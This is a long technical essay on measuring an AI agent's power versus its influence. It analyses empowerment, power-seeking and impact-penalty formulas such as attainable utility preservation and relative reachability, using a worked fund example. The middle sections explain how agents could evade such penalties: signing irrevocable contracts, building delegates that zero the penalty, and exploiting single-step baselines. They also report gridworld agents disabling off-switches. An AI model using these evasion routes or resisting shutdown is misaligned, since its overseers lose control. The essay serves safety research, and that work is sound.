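# Measuring an agent's influence over outcomes instead of counting its remaining options

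## Why an agent can lose options and still settle the outcome

A measure of power assigns a number or a rank to an agent's situation according to how much the agent can do in it. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach an outcome, such as a person, a company or a computer program. AI safety researchers have adopted such measures because many of them expect capable AI systems to gather power almost regardless of their goals, since money and information help with nearly everything. Testing that claim, or building a system that behaves differently, requires a definition of power precise enough to compute.

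Most existing definitions of power count the options an agent still has. This works well for keys and bank balances, but badly when an agent gives up options to secure the result it wanted. For instance, an agent that signs a contract nobody can cancel has fewer options afterwards, and so less measured power, even though it has just decided what will happen. Other measures estimate how much of the outcome is due to the agent.

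### States, policies and options

In the standard formal model, a state is a full description of the world at one moment, an action is a move open to the agent in that state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible state. Because chance and other people also affect what happens, a policy usually leads to a probability distribution over outcomes rather than one certain outcome. This distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls it a lottery.

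An option-based measure of power depends on which outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, an agent can still bring about from its present state. The agent's past actions affect its score only by changing what it can do next. Influence, by contrast, is the difference that an agent's action, policy or goal makes to what happens, so an agent can have had a great deal of influence and have no options left.

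A small example separates the two. At time 1 a fund will pay one of four projects, A, B, C or D. Trustees left to themselves choose each project with probability 1/4. An agent wants the fund to pay A, and at time 0 it has three possible moves:

- Wait. The agent may make a request at time 1. The trustees honour it with probability 1/2, and otherwise they choose as they would have done anyway.
- Take over. The fund pays whichever project the agent requests at time 1. If the agent makes no request, the trustees choose.
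- Lock. The agent signs an irrevocable contract under which the fund pays a project that the agent names, here A. Nobody can amend the contract afterwards, and that includes the agent.

After Wait, a request for A succeeds with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8, and each of the other projects still has a 1/8 chance of being paid. After Take over, a request for A is certain to succeed. After Lock, the fund is certain to pay A regardless of requests. All the calculations below are for time 1, after the agent's move and before the payment.

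### Three ways of counting options

Empowerment is the oldest of the three measures considered here. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the standard account. They treat the agent's actions as messages sent into the world and the later state, as the agent's sensors pick it up, as the signal that arrives. Mutual information, written I(S; A), is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action A from the later state S. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways p(a) in which the agent might choose its actions from its present state r:

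E(r) = max over p(a) of I(S; A | r)

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity. It is zero bits if actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if the agent has perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives both limits and describes empowerment as a measure of possibility. Salge and colleagues also say explicitly that it concerns how the agent could affect the world, whatever it then does.

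Take over gives the agent perfect control over four outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After Wait, if the agent requests all four projects equally often, the payments are also evenly spread, with an uncertainty of 2 bits. Knowing the request reduces that uncertainty to about 1.55 bits, the entropy of the distribution (5/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8). The difference, about 0.45 bits, is the agent's empowerment, because the four requests are symmetrical and no other way of choosing among them gives a larger difference. After Lock, the fund pays A whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment is 0.

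These figures depend on what counts as the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by adding a sensor that selects the parts of the future state the agent wants to control. In the fund example, the sensor reads only which project the fund pays. The figures do not depend on how much is at stake, so a fund of ten pounds and a fund of ten billion both give 2 bits.

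Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the definition. They begin from a view with a long standing in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in their setting is a reward function R, which attaches a number to each state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent could expect to collect from state s onwards if it acted perfectly, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is an average over goals:

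POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the present state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A simplified form is enough for the fund. It uses four equally likely goals, one for each project, and leaves out discounting. Each goal is worth 1 if the fund pays that project and 0 otherwise. After Wait, the agent can reach 5/8 on any goal, so the average best attainable value is 5/8. After Take over, that average is 1. After Lock, the agent would get 1 if its goal were A and 0 if its goal were B, C or D, so the average is 1/4.

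This ordering does not result from the simplification. If each project's reward is instead an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and nothing happens after the reward is received, the full formula gives 0.65 after Wait, 0.8 after Take over and 0.5 after Lock.

The choice of goals to average over does matter. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a single state gives that state maximal POWER, even if it is a dead end. If all the weight is on goal A, Lock scores 1, the same as Take over. Someone who already knows what the agent wants could therefore correct the score. But averaging is meant to measure power without that knowledge, and the corrected score would also be 1 for an agent that wanted A and did nothing, if the trustees were going to pay A anyway.

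Tarsney compares sets of lotteries instead of measuring power with a single number. An agent has at least as much power in one position as in another if every lottery it could bring about from the second is also available from the first. He adds stricter versions, and versions that let outcomes be relabeled, so that being able to secure A counts the same as being able to secure B. Take over gives the agent what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Lock leaves it with only one lottery, A for certain.

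The three approaches differ slightly here. Empowerment and the average both rank Lock below Wait, while Tarsney's relations do not rank the two positions at all. After Wait, the agent cannot raise any project's probability above 5/8, so its set does not include the single lottery that Lock provides, even if the labels are changed. Tarsney argues that such gaps are unavoidable if a ranking of power is to predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose, and the fund example supports him. The size of the set does not determine which position agents prefer. If each agent cares about only one project, and each project is equally likely to be the favourite, a quarter of agents would prefer a contract for A to the position after Wait. If each agent is instead content with any project except one, three quarters would prefer the contract, since A is probably acceptable to them and the contract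 removes all risk.

Tarsney also considers a single number, found by taking the highest probability the agent could give each possible set of outcomes and averaging over all the sets. For the fund, this average is about 0.72 after Wait, 0.94 after Take over and 0.5 after Lock, so returning to a single number restores the familiar order.

| Move at time 0 | Chance of A if the agent pursues A | Empowerment at time 1 | Average best attainable value at time 1 |
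|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5/8 | about 0.45 bits | 5/8 |
| Take over | 1 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Lock | 1 | 0 bits | 1/4 |

If the agent had broken down at time 0, leaving the trustees to choose, it would have received the same scores as Lock. Its empowerment at time 1 would be 0. Each of the four goals would come true with probability 1/4, so its average best attainable value would be 1/4. Tarsney's averaged number would also be the same, at 0.5. Salge and colleagues describe an agent with zero empowerment as equivalent to a dead one, which is a fair description of what the agent can do next. But the agent that signed the contract determined the payment, whereas the broken agent had no effect on it.

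### Charging an agent for its own power

This matters because one proposal for making AI systems safer relies on such scores. The proposal is an own-power penalty, a term in the system's objective that penalises increases in its own measured power. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses an early version under the heading of penalising influence. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that should preferably not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it never intends to use the water there. A penalty on empowerment might keep the robot out.

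Under such a penalty, the agent in the fund example gets 1 point if the fund pays A, minus λ times any increase in its average best attainable value over what it would have had after Wait. The comparison has to be with Wait because at time 0 the agent can still write any project into a contract, so its average is already at the maximum and no action could increase it. Wait is then worth 5/8 to the agent. Take over is worth 1 − (3/8)λ because it raises the average from 5/8 to 1. Lock is worth the full 1 because it lowers the average and so incurs no penalty.

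Without the penalty, the agent is indifferent between Lock and Take over, because both guarantee A. Any positive λ makes it prefer Lock. Setting λ above 1 also makes Take over worse than Wait, which deters the agent from taking over even though it could still change the outcome afterwards. The penalty does nothing to deter Lock, which leaves nobody able to change the outcome. Measuring power in bits changes only the threshold, to about 0.24. If the designer penalises the level of empowerment instead of the increase, as Amodei and colleagues' suggestion of minimising it would imply, the agent incurs a small penalty for Wait and still none for Lock.

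Amodei and colleagues did not think the idea would work as written. They observed that empowerment measures precision of control more than size of effect, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses is worth at most one bit. They also noted that an agent could lower its score by destroying a vase, because it could no longer choose to break the vase later. Lock is similar in that the agent reduces its options by doing what the designer was worried about. But smashing the vase gains the robot only a lower score, whereas Lock also gets the agent exactly what it wanted, so the agent would have an incentive to choose Lock even without a penalty.

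Instead of applying a penalty, the safety interlock described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) shuts an agent down once its measured power passes a fixed limit. A limit of 1 bit of empowerment would stop the agent after Take over but leave it running after Lock. Shutting it down after Lock would be pointless anyway, because the contract would stay in force. Holtman acknowledges a similar problem with sub-agents, which the main agent builds to work for it. The interlock may stop the main agent too late, when a sub-agent is already running and will continue without it.

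*Low impact agency*, a 2023 review of this literature, explains that the sub-agent problem arises because limits on an agent's power refer to that agent's own states and actions. An agent with a reason not to increase its own abilities can therefore place them in something else. One possible repair is to add up the options of the agent and everything it has built, as Holtman intends his interlock to do. That could catch a sub-agent, which still has choices to make, but not the contract, which has none. Penalties that also apply to lost options, such as Turner's attainable utility preservation in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and the measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), treat Lock differently.

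### What a measure of influence has to do

This doesn't make option-based measures wrong about what they are meant to measure. Tarsney wants to know which positions an agent with unknown goals would try to reach, so it is right to look at the lotteries still available to the agent. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. But it is a mistake to treat a low score as evidence that an agent has had little effect.

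In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) call empowerment "potential influence" and prove that it sets an upper limit on how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens from the present state onwards. In the locked fund, that limit is zero at time 1, because the fund would still pay A even if the agent came to want B overnight. But the fund pays A because of what the agent wanted at time 0.

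The result therefore depends on when empowerment is measured. Just before the agent moves, its empowerment over the payment is 2 bits, because it could name any of the four projects in the contract. This number is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the moves, because it is the same whether the agent then signs or waits. Just after the agent signs, the number is 0. An observer who looks only at levels of power would see this drop after Lock, but not that the agent had used its power to settle the payment.

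No one else has gained the option the agent lost. At time 1 the trustees cannot change the payment either, and the contract is a document, so it has no options. Everyone's options over the payment therefore add up to zero, even though the outcome is completely settled and would have had a one-in-four chance if the agent had not been involved.

The fund can therefore be used to test any proposed measure of influence. The measure should score Lock differently from an agent that broke down and did nothing. The timing of the score also matters, because a measure that responds at time 0 could be used to prevent the signature, while one that responds only when the money moves at time 1 can only help explain it. The measure also has to assign the influence to the agent that signed (which may no longer exist when the fund pays), to the contract, or to the trustees who used to decide.

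## Penalties on gained and lost options

The own-power penalty missed Lock because it counted only increases in the agent's average attainable value. A penalty can also count options the agent loses. Two such penalties come from research on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase in its path. Both are still option-based measures, but they give Lock a high score.

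### Two formulas

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. They assumed that designers would often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction only helps if the agent can still pursue the right goal by then, and nobody can write that goal down in advance. The designers therefore supply a set of auxiliary goals as stand-ins, and the agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

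PENALTY(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i perfectly. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals. It divides the penalty by a scaling term, then maximises the reward for its real task minus λ times the result. The scaling term is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and it stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

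The relative reachability measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* looks at states instead of goals. In its simplest form, the reachability R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from state x to state y. A discounted form also counts how long the journey takes. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

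The agent is in state s, and s′ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing. "Doing nothing" has more than one possible definition, which is a separate problem. Taking the maximum with 0 discards every gain, so the penalty counts only states the agent has made harder to reach.

Both formulas compute a list of differences in value, apply a function to each difference and add up the results. The function can count only losses, only gains or both, and a designer can choose among these independently of the choice between goals and states.

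Each formula compares the options one at a time before adding up the results. The own-power penalty averages over goals before comparing, so a loss on one goal can cancel a gain on another. Empowerment has a similar weakness. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it may be able to reach as many states as before, and its empowerment may not change, but relative reachability would still penalize the agent for removing the sushi.

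### Scores for the fund example

For the fund, the auxiliary goals are the same four as before, one for each project. Wait counts as doing nothing. The table gives the mean change per goal and leaves out the scaling term, which would divide every score by the same number. The last row shows the agent that broke down at time 0.

| Position at time 1 | Best chance of A | Best chance of B, of C and of D | Both directions | Increases only | Decreases only |
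|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Wait | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After Take over | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| After Lock | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.094 | 0.47 |
| After a breakdown | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

Lock raises the agent's best chance of A by 3/8 and lowers its best chance of each other project by 5/8. Averaging the sizes of these gains and losses gives Lock a score of (3/8 + 3 × 5/8) / 4, or about 0.56. Take over raises all four chances by 3/8, so it scores 0.375.

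If only increases count, Lock's penalty is a quarter of Take over's, because only one of the four goals has gained. This is still more than Lock's own-power penalty, since the losses on B, C and D no longer cancel the gain on A. If only decreases count, Take over has no penalty, because the agent has lost nothing, and Lock has a penalty of 0.47. Counting only decreases is the same as relative reachability without discounting, applied to the four possible payments.

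An agent that wants A gets 1 from Lock or Take over, minus λ times the action's score, and 5/8 from Wait. If the penalty counts both increases and decreases, the agent prefers Take over to Lock at any positive λ, but it waits once λ passes 1. If the penalty counts only increases, the agent chooses Lock at any positive λ below 4. If the penalty counts only decreases, the agent takes over however large λ is.

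So only the version that penalizes both gained and lost options can deter both moves at a moderate λ, and someone still has to set λ high enough. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner compared λ to a knob that controls how much impact an AI system may have. He expected competing firms to turn the knob too far, which was one reason he had become less hopeful about the approach.

The breakdown row shows a limit of these measures. The broken agent had no effect on the payment, but it lost 3/8 on every goal, so the two-way penalty is as large for it as for Take over. This is partly deliberate, because Turner and his co-authors wanted an agent that accepts being shut down but has no reason to shut itself down. It also means that most of Lock's score comes from what the agent gave up, and little from what it decided. An agent that only signed away its right to make requests would also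 score 0.375, without settling anything.

The ranking of Lock above Take over also depends on how much say the agent would have had by waiting. Let w be its best chance of getting any given project after Wait. Under the two-way penalty, Lock scores (1 + 2w) / 4 and Take over scores 1 − w, so Lock gets the larger penalty only if w is greater than 1/2. (The threshold is 1/2 for any number of projects.) In the fund example, w is 5/8. If the trustees ignored all requests, w would be 1/4, Lock would score 0.375 and Take over 0.75, and the penalty would push the agent towards the contract. An agent with little say has few options to lose by signing, even though the trustees lose just as much.

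Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a similar objection with Turner. When a robot breaks a vase, the loss that seems to matter is that the owner can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities instead. Designers know which actions a robot can take, whereas a person's possible actions are hard to specify. He also hoped that keeping the robot correctable and able to do the right thing would limit how much people could lose. This does not hold for Lock, because correcting the agent after it has signed does not change the payment.

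### What happened in the gridworlds

The authors of both formulas tested them in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five. In each, the agent had at most 20 steps, earned 1 point for completing its task, and lost 2 points on a hidden performance score if it caused a particular side effect:

- Options: the agent can jam a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or take a slightly longer route.
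- Damage: a person is pacing across the agent's path.
- Correction: the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch.
- Offset: the agent earns its point by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put the vase back afterwards.
- Interference: a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should let it through.

The experiments used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals, each giving every state a value between 0 and 1, and set λ to 0.67. An ordinary learning agent with no penalty jammed the crate, ran into the person and disabled the off-switch. An agent penalized for both increases and decreases, which planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the grid, got the best outcome in all five worlds. When penalized only for decreases, the same agent failed Correction and passed the other four. Relative reachability also failed Correction because it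 penalizes only decreases, and it failed Offset because of its baseline.

Correction is a small version of Take over. An agent that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the off-switch increases the value it can attain for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone does not penalize this gain. This was the main argument Turner and his co-authors gave for penalizing gains as well, although a designer would not normally object to an agent becoming better at the right goal.

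Penalizing both gains and losses didn't help when the agent's action was compared with only a single idle step. A simpler version of the agent, which learned without a model of the grid, also disabled the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.996, running forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996), or 250, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown should be about that large. But an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so comparing with a single idle step gives a penalty of only 1. The planning agent avoided this problem by comparing outcomes several steps later.

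*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports similar tests. The researchers trained a simple learning agent with each combination of measure, baseline and direction, tuned the penalty weight separately for each, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In their version of the crate problem, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the safe route. An older measure, which only checks whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, failed with every baseline. This measure's penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible move, so an agent that has to move the crate anyway gets no extra penalty for jamming it in the corner.

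The researchers also ran the off-switch test, using only baselines that do not update as the agent acts. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch under both measures, while agents penalized for increases as well left it alone. This supports the earlier result with a different baseline. But the result depends on how the test represents shutdown, since the pattern did not hold in another gridworld where the interrupted agent got stuck instead of the episode ending. They warned that penalizing gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want.

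Penalizing lost options also has a drawback. In the grids that Turner and his co-authors used, reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it every chance of pursuing an auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. The formula treats options lost by completing a task the same as options lost by signing an irrevocable contract.

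Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tried the method in much larger, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The agent needed only one random auxiliary goal to avoid many side effects and still complete its task, with modest overhead. Turner describes the resulting behaviour as "option-preserving". This is good evidence that the penalty protects crates and vases, but in none of these tests could the agent build something that would act for it.

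### Delegates that leave the score unchanged

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had worked on earlier impact measures, argued that such a chance would defeat the penalty, because the agent could build a delegate, a second agent that pursues the first one's aim. In one of his examples, an agent is penalised for any change in how quickly it could reach a teleporter that would make it very powerful. Without a delegate, the agent completes its task by zigzagging along a corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter. But it can also assemble a delegate on a neighbouring square without changing its distance from the teleporter. The delegate then walks straight to the teleporter, and the first agent's score does not change.

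The general argument relies on the definition of Qᵢ, which supposes that the agent switches to pursuing auxiliary goal i. Armstrong makes four assumptions:

- The agent can build the delegate in a single step.
- The delegate can see what the agent is doing.
- The delegate can take itself apart, or otherwise help or hinder the agent by exactly the right amount.
- Left to itself, the delegate would produce no more of any auxiliary goal than the agent could have achieved after doing nothing.

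The agent gives the delegate a conditional instruction for the next turn. If the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the delegate takes itself apart. Otherwise it pursues the agent's real aim. Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent will switch to auxiliary goal i, in which case the delegate disappears and the agent is where it would have been had it done nothing. Qᵢ(s, build) therefore equals Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every i, and the penalty is zero. In reality the agent never switches. It does nothing from then on, which incurs no penalty, and the delegate can act without limits after that first turn.

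A change to the contract in the fund example has the same effect. Suppose the contract pays A unless the agent objects at time 1. If the agent objects, the contract lapses and the trustees treat its request as they would have after Wait. The agent wants A, so it never objects, and the fund is as certain to pay A as it was after Lock.

With B, C and D as the auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero. An agent that wanted B could still object and request it with a 5/8 chance of success, the same as after Wait, and this is also true of C and D. Empowerment rises from about 0.45 bits after Wait to about 0.91 bits, because silence now guarantees A and the agent can still make its other requests. A penalty on empowerment would therefore apply to this contract but not to Lock, while attainable utility preservation with these three goals does the opposite.

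The score of zero depends on leaving A out of the auxiliary goals. Including A breaks Armstrong's fourth assumption, because the contract delivers A with certainty, while after waiting the agent could have had at most a 5/8 chance of it. The two-way score then rises to 0.094, entirely because of the gain on A. This is a sixth of the score for Lock, so an agent that wants A would still choose the contract with the exit at any λ between 0 and 4. Random auxiliary goals like those in the gridworlds would usually produce some penalty too, because they assign A a value, and the agent's attainable value rises whenever getting A for certain is worth more than the gamble that follows a request.

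An agent cannot avoid the penalty this way with a fixed, unconditional contract, because nothing in the contract depends on what the agent does later. The exit has to work, because the penalty measures what would happen if the agent used it. After Lock, an agent that came to want B would get nothing, and a penalty that counts losses includes that loss. The two-way penalty is therefore better at detecting a process that nobody can stop than one that the agent could stop but never will.

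Armstrong found the same asymmetry in delegates. If the penalty applies to gains, the agent benefits from a delegate it does not control, because the delegate's abilities then don't count as the agent's own. If the penalty applies to losses, the agent needs a delegate that would still obey it. In his example, an agent has to give up its own legs to make the delegate mobile. Unless the delegate would obey it, the agent can no longer reach the places it could reach before and is penalized for that loss. Lock is like a delegate that doesn't obey the agent, which explains why it scores so low when only gains count.

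### Replies and repairs

Armstrong acknowledged that his weakest assumption is that the agent can build its delegate in a single step. A real agent would have to assemble the delegate piece by piece, and any of those steps might change the agent's attainable values. He replied only that nobody had proved the construction impossible, and that a very capable agent would probably find a way. Turner pointed out that Armstrong also gives the agent a much larger set of actions by letting it write any program into the delegate. But Turner accepted that the formal measure of power could fail to match the agent's real power, and considered this the main open problem for measures of impact.

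One possible fix is to measure the delegate's attainable values as well as the agent's. This requires identifying the delegate in advance and specifying what it could do. Armstrong objected that the delegate might just be a boulder that the agent sets rolling. Asking what the boulder could achieve if it changed direction makes no sense, and much the same is true of a delegate with fixed programming or a contract.

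Another proposal was to penalize any change in how well anyone would achieve the auxiliary goals, instead of assuming that the agent itself pursues them. The penalty would then cover changes in the delegate's abilities, but also in people's, so the agent would have a reason to keep people from getting better at achieving those goals.

Turner's own fix was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's real goal. He reasoned that an agent gathers power to get more of what it wants, so it cannot benefit from a delegate without becoming better able to achieve that goal. In the fund example, this fix penalizes the contract with an exit. If A is the only auxiliary goal, that contract, Lock and Take over each raise the best chance of A from 5/8 to 1, so each receives a penalty of 0.375.

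Other researchers doubted that this was an improvement. Rohin Shah argued that it makes the penalty directly oppose the task, so that the agent either does nothing or behaves as if there were no penalty, depending on λ. The fund example supports his argument, since the agent is indifferent between the three moves when λ is below 1 and waits when λ is above 1. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the relative reachability paper, objected that the new version no longer protects anything the agent does not need for its own goal. She also noted that Turner had tested it only on the off-switch problem. In that test, a refined version that penalized only increases disabled the switch when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original version without a model.

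Armstrong also described a way around this version, which Ofer, another participant in the discussion, had pointed out first. It works because the penalty compares each action with a single idle step. The agent programs the delegate so that finishing it on time or one turn late leads to the same result. A delegate finished on time holds the agent back for a turn before starting work, while one finished late starts immediately. Building and idling then give the agent the same expected value at every turn, so building incurs no penalty. Turner largely agreed and wondered whether some other design could remove the incentive.

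An agent can exploit the same comparison using a fixed contract, without a delegate. In the fund example, an agent that waits at time 0 loses the chance to sign. If the offer stayed open for another day, the agent could get A for certain by signing now or later, so the simplest form of Turner's own-goal penalty would be zero for Lock. With all four projects as auxiliary goals, the two-way penalty for Lock would still be 0.75, because signing for A would end the agent's chance of signing for B, C or D.

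## Counterfactual influence: what would have happened otherwise

Penalties on lost options give Lock a high score, but mostly for the options the agent gave up. Comparing the payment after the contract with what it would have been without the contract measures influence more directly. Courts use a simple version of this comparison, the but-for test, to determine whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

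### Comparing two actions

A causal model makes the comparison precise. It lists the relevant variables and gives each one an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and chance. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of the outcome Y in the altered model.

For an action and an outcome that each either happen or don't, the usual contrast is the average causal effect:

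ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

In the fund example, let X = 1 stand for Lock and X = 0 for waiting and then making no request. Let Y = 1 mean that the fund pays A. The contract guarantees payment to A, while the trustees would choose A with probability 1/4 if left alone, so the average causal effect is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If the outcome is a number, researchers usually compare averages instead. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) points out that this misses any effect that doesn't change the average. Suppose the projects are numbered 1 to 4 and a contract makes the fund toss a coin between projects 2 and 3. The average project number is 2.5 with or without the contract, but under the contract projects 1 and 4 can no longer get the money.

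The total variation distance avoids this problem because it compares whole distributions:

TV = ½ × sum over outcomes y of |P(y | do(a)) − P(y | do(a′))|

The coin-toss contract scores 1/2. Lock, compared with waiting silently, scores ½ × (3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 3/4. Taking over and requesting A also scores 3/4, and waiting and requesting A scores 3/8. An agent that broke down at time 0 scores 0, because the trustees choose exactly as they would have done anyway. This is the distinction that the option-based scores in the first section could not make. (All these scores use silence as the baseline, and other baselines give other numbers.)

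For Lock, the 3/4 is also the probability that the contract changes the payment, since the payment stays the same only if the trustees would have chosen A anyway. In general, though, total variation distance is only a lower bound on the probability that the outcome changes. Suppose an agent shifts the trustees' choice by one place, from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The payment always changes, but each project still has a 1/4 chance of receiving it, so the distance is 0. Janzing and colleagues make the same objection to the average causal effect, using a logic gate that outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Flipping the first input always flips the output, but if the second input is a fair coin toss, the output is 1 half the time whatever the first input is.

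### Exercised and potential influence

Mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment, can miss counterfactual influence. If the agent is certain to lock A, neither its action nor the payment varies, so the mutual information between them is 0 bits.

The mutual information score rises as the agent becomes less predictable. If the agent signs for A 97% of the time and for each other project 1% of the time, the score is about 0.24 bits. If it picks one of the four contracts by drawing lots, the score is 2 bits. The score therefore makes an agent with a fixed aim look weaker than one with no aim, even though the contracts are equally binding in every case.

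It can also be positive when the agent has no influence. An agent might read the trustees' minutes and then request whichever project they have already chosen. Its requests would match the payments perfectly, giving 2 bits, but the fund would have paid the same projects without the requests.

Ay and Polani proposed a measure called information flow in 2008 to separate influence from this kind of coincidence. It has the form of mutual information, but uses the probabilities that follow from interventions:

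I(X → Y) = sum over x and y of P(x) P(y | do(x)) log₂ [P(y | do(x)) / sum over x′ of P(x′) P(y | do(x′))]

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains that this ignores everything upstream of X, which removes any association due to a common cause. For the agent that reads the minutes, imposing a request from outside breaks the link between the request and the trustees' decision. The payments are then evenly spread whatever the request is, so the information flow is 0.

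For the agent that always locks A, the flow is 0 bits, the same as the mutual information. Although the flow is calculated by intervening, the formula still weights each action by its actual frequency, P(x), and Lock A has all the weight. To get a positive score, the analyst also has to change the weights. Imposing each of the four possible contracts with probability 1/4 gives 2 bits, because each contract leads to a different payment.

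No record of this agent's behaviour includes a contract for B, so no such record could provide that figure. Janzing and colleagues assume that a causal mechanism has a definite response even to inputs that never occur, but note that observation cannot reveal it. To find it, someone would have to read the contract's terms or try other contracts in a simulation.

Janzing and colleagues treat mutual information as the factual influence of one variable on another, and channel capacity as its potential influence. For an agent, these correspond to exercised and potential influence. The capacity here is the agent's empowerment just before it moves, which is 2 bits whichever move follows. Mutual information is meant to capture exercised influence, but it is 0 for an agent that always makes the same move. The contrast of 3/4 avoids both problems because it compares the move the agent made with one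 specific alternative.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) argues that any intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. This is a fair criticism of the 2-bit figure, which describes a fund where someone hands out contracts at random rather than one where the agent always wants A. The objection has less force against the contrast, because finding out what a signature changed requires considering a world without it.

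Interventional measures also differ from one another. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) contrasts information flow with a newer measure, causal information gain, which is based on how much an intervention changes uncertainty. When the agent is certain to lock A, the payment is already certain. Imposing a contract for B changes the payment but leaves the uncertainty at zero, so there is no causal information gain.

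### Cutting the connection

Janzing and colleagues' own measure, causal strength, intervenes on the connection between two variables, shown as an arrow in a causal graph. They cut the arrow and feed the effect random values in place of the cause's actual values, drawing them independently from the cause's usual distribution. The arrow's strength is the relative entropy between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut. Relative entropy measures, in bits, how far one distribution departs from another.

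One example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. Causal strength measures how much that random allocation would change the existing pattern of infections.

Janzing and colleagues require causal strength to equal mutual information when the action is the only cause of the outcome. Causal strength is therefore 0 for the agent that always locks A, because a random draw from its distribution of actions is always Lock A. They preferred mutual information to channel capacity because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data. That reason makes sense for a vaccine given to thousands of people, but much less for a contract that an agent signs once.

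Causal strength is a better measure than total variation distance or information flow when an agent reacts to what others do. Suppose the agent sees the trustees' choice, can then move it on by zero, one, two or three places, and always picks the number that brings the payment to A. Any fixed number of places would leave each project equally likely to be paid, so the total variation distance between any two fixed actions is 0, and so is the information flow. If the agent's moves were random and unrelated to the trustees' choice, A's chance of being paid would fall from 1 to 1/4. Causal strength gives this difference as log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

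Another way to detect this agent is to intervene on its policy. Replacing "always bring the payment to A" with "never move it" changes the distribution by 3/4, the same as for Lock. An action-by-action comparison misses influence that comes from adjusting to circumstances, which is a reason to compare policies whenever the agent can respond to what it sees. (Interventions on the agent's goal go one step further back.)

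### Two contracts for the same project

Now suppose two AI systems each sign a contract for A, and either contract is enough to bind the fund. If the first system had not signed, the fund would still pay A, so the first system scores 0, and the second scores 0 for the same reason. But if neither had signed, the trustees would have chosen, and the distance between that case and the actual outcome is 3/4. Scoring each system separately therefore misses the influence they had together.

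The but-for test has the same weakness. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it in *Causes and Explanations* with two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would have done so shortly afterwards. Most people would still call fire A the actual cause.

Their solution is to look for dependence under some contingency, that is, after changing other facts as well. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

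- The event and the outcome both happened.
- Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the event. The event must also remain enough for the outcome under that contingency, even if the variables linking the two are put back to their actual values.
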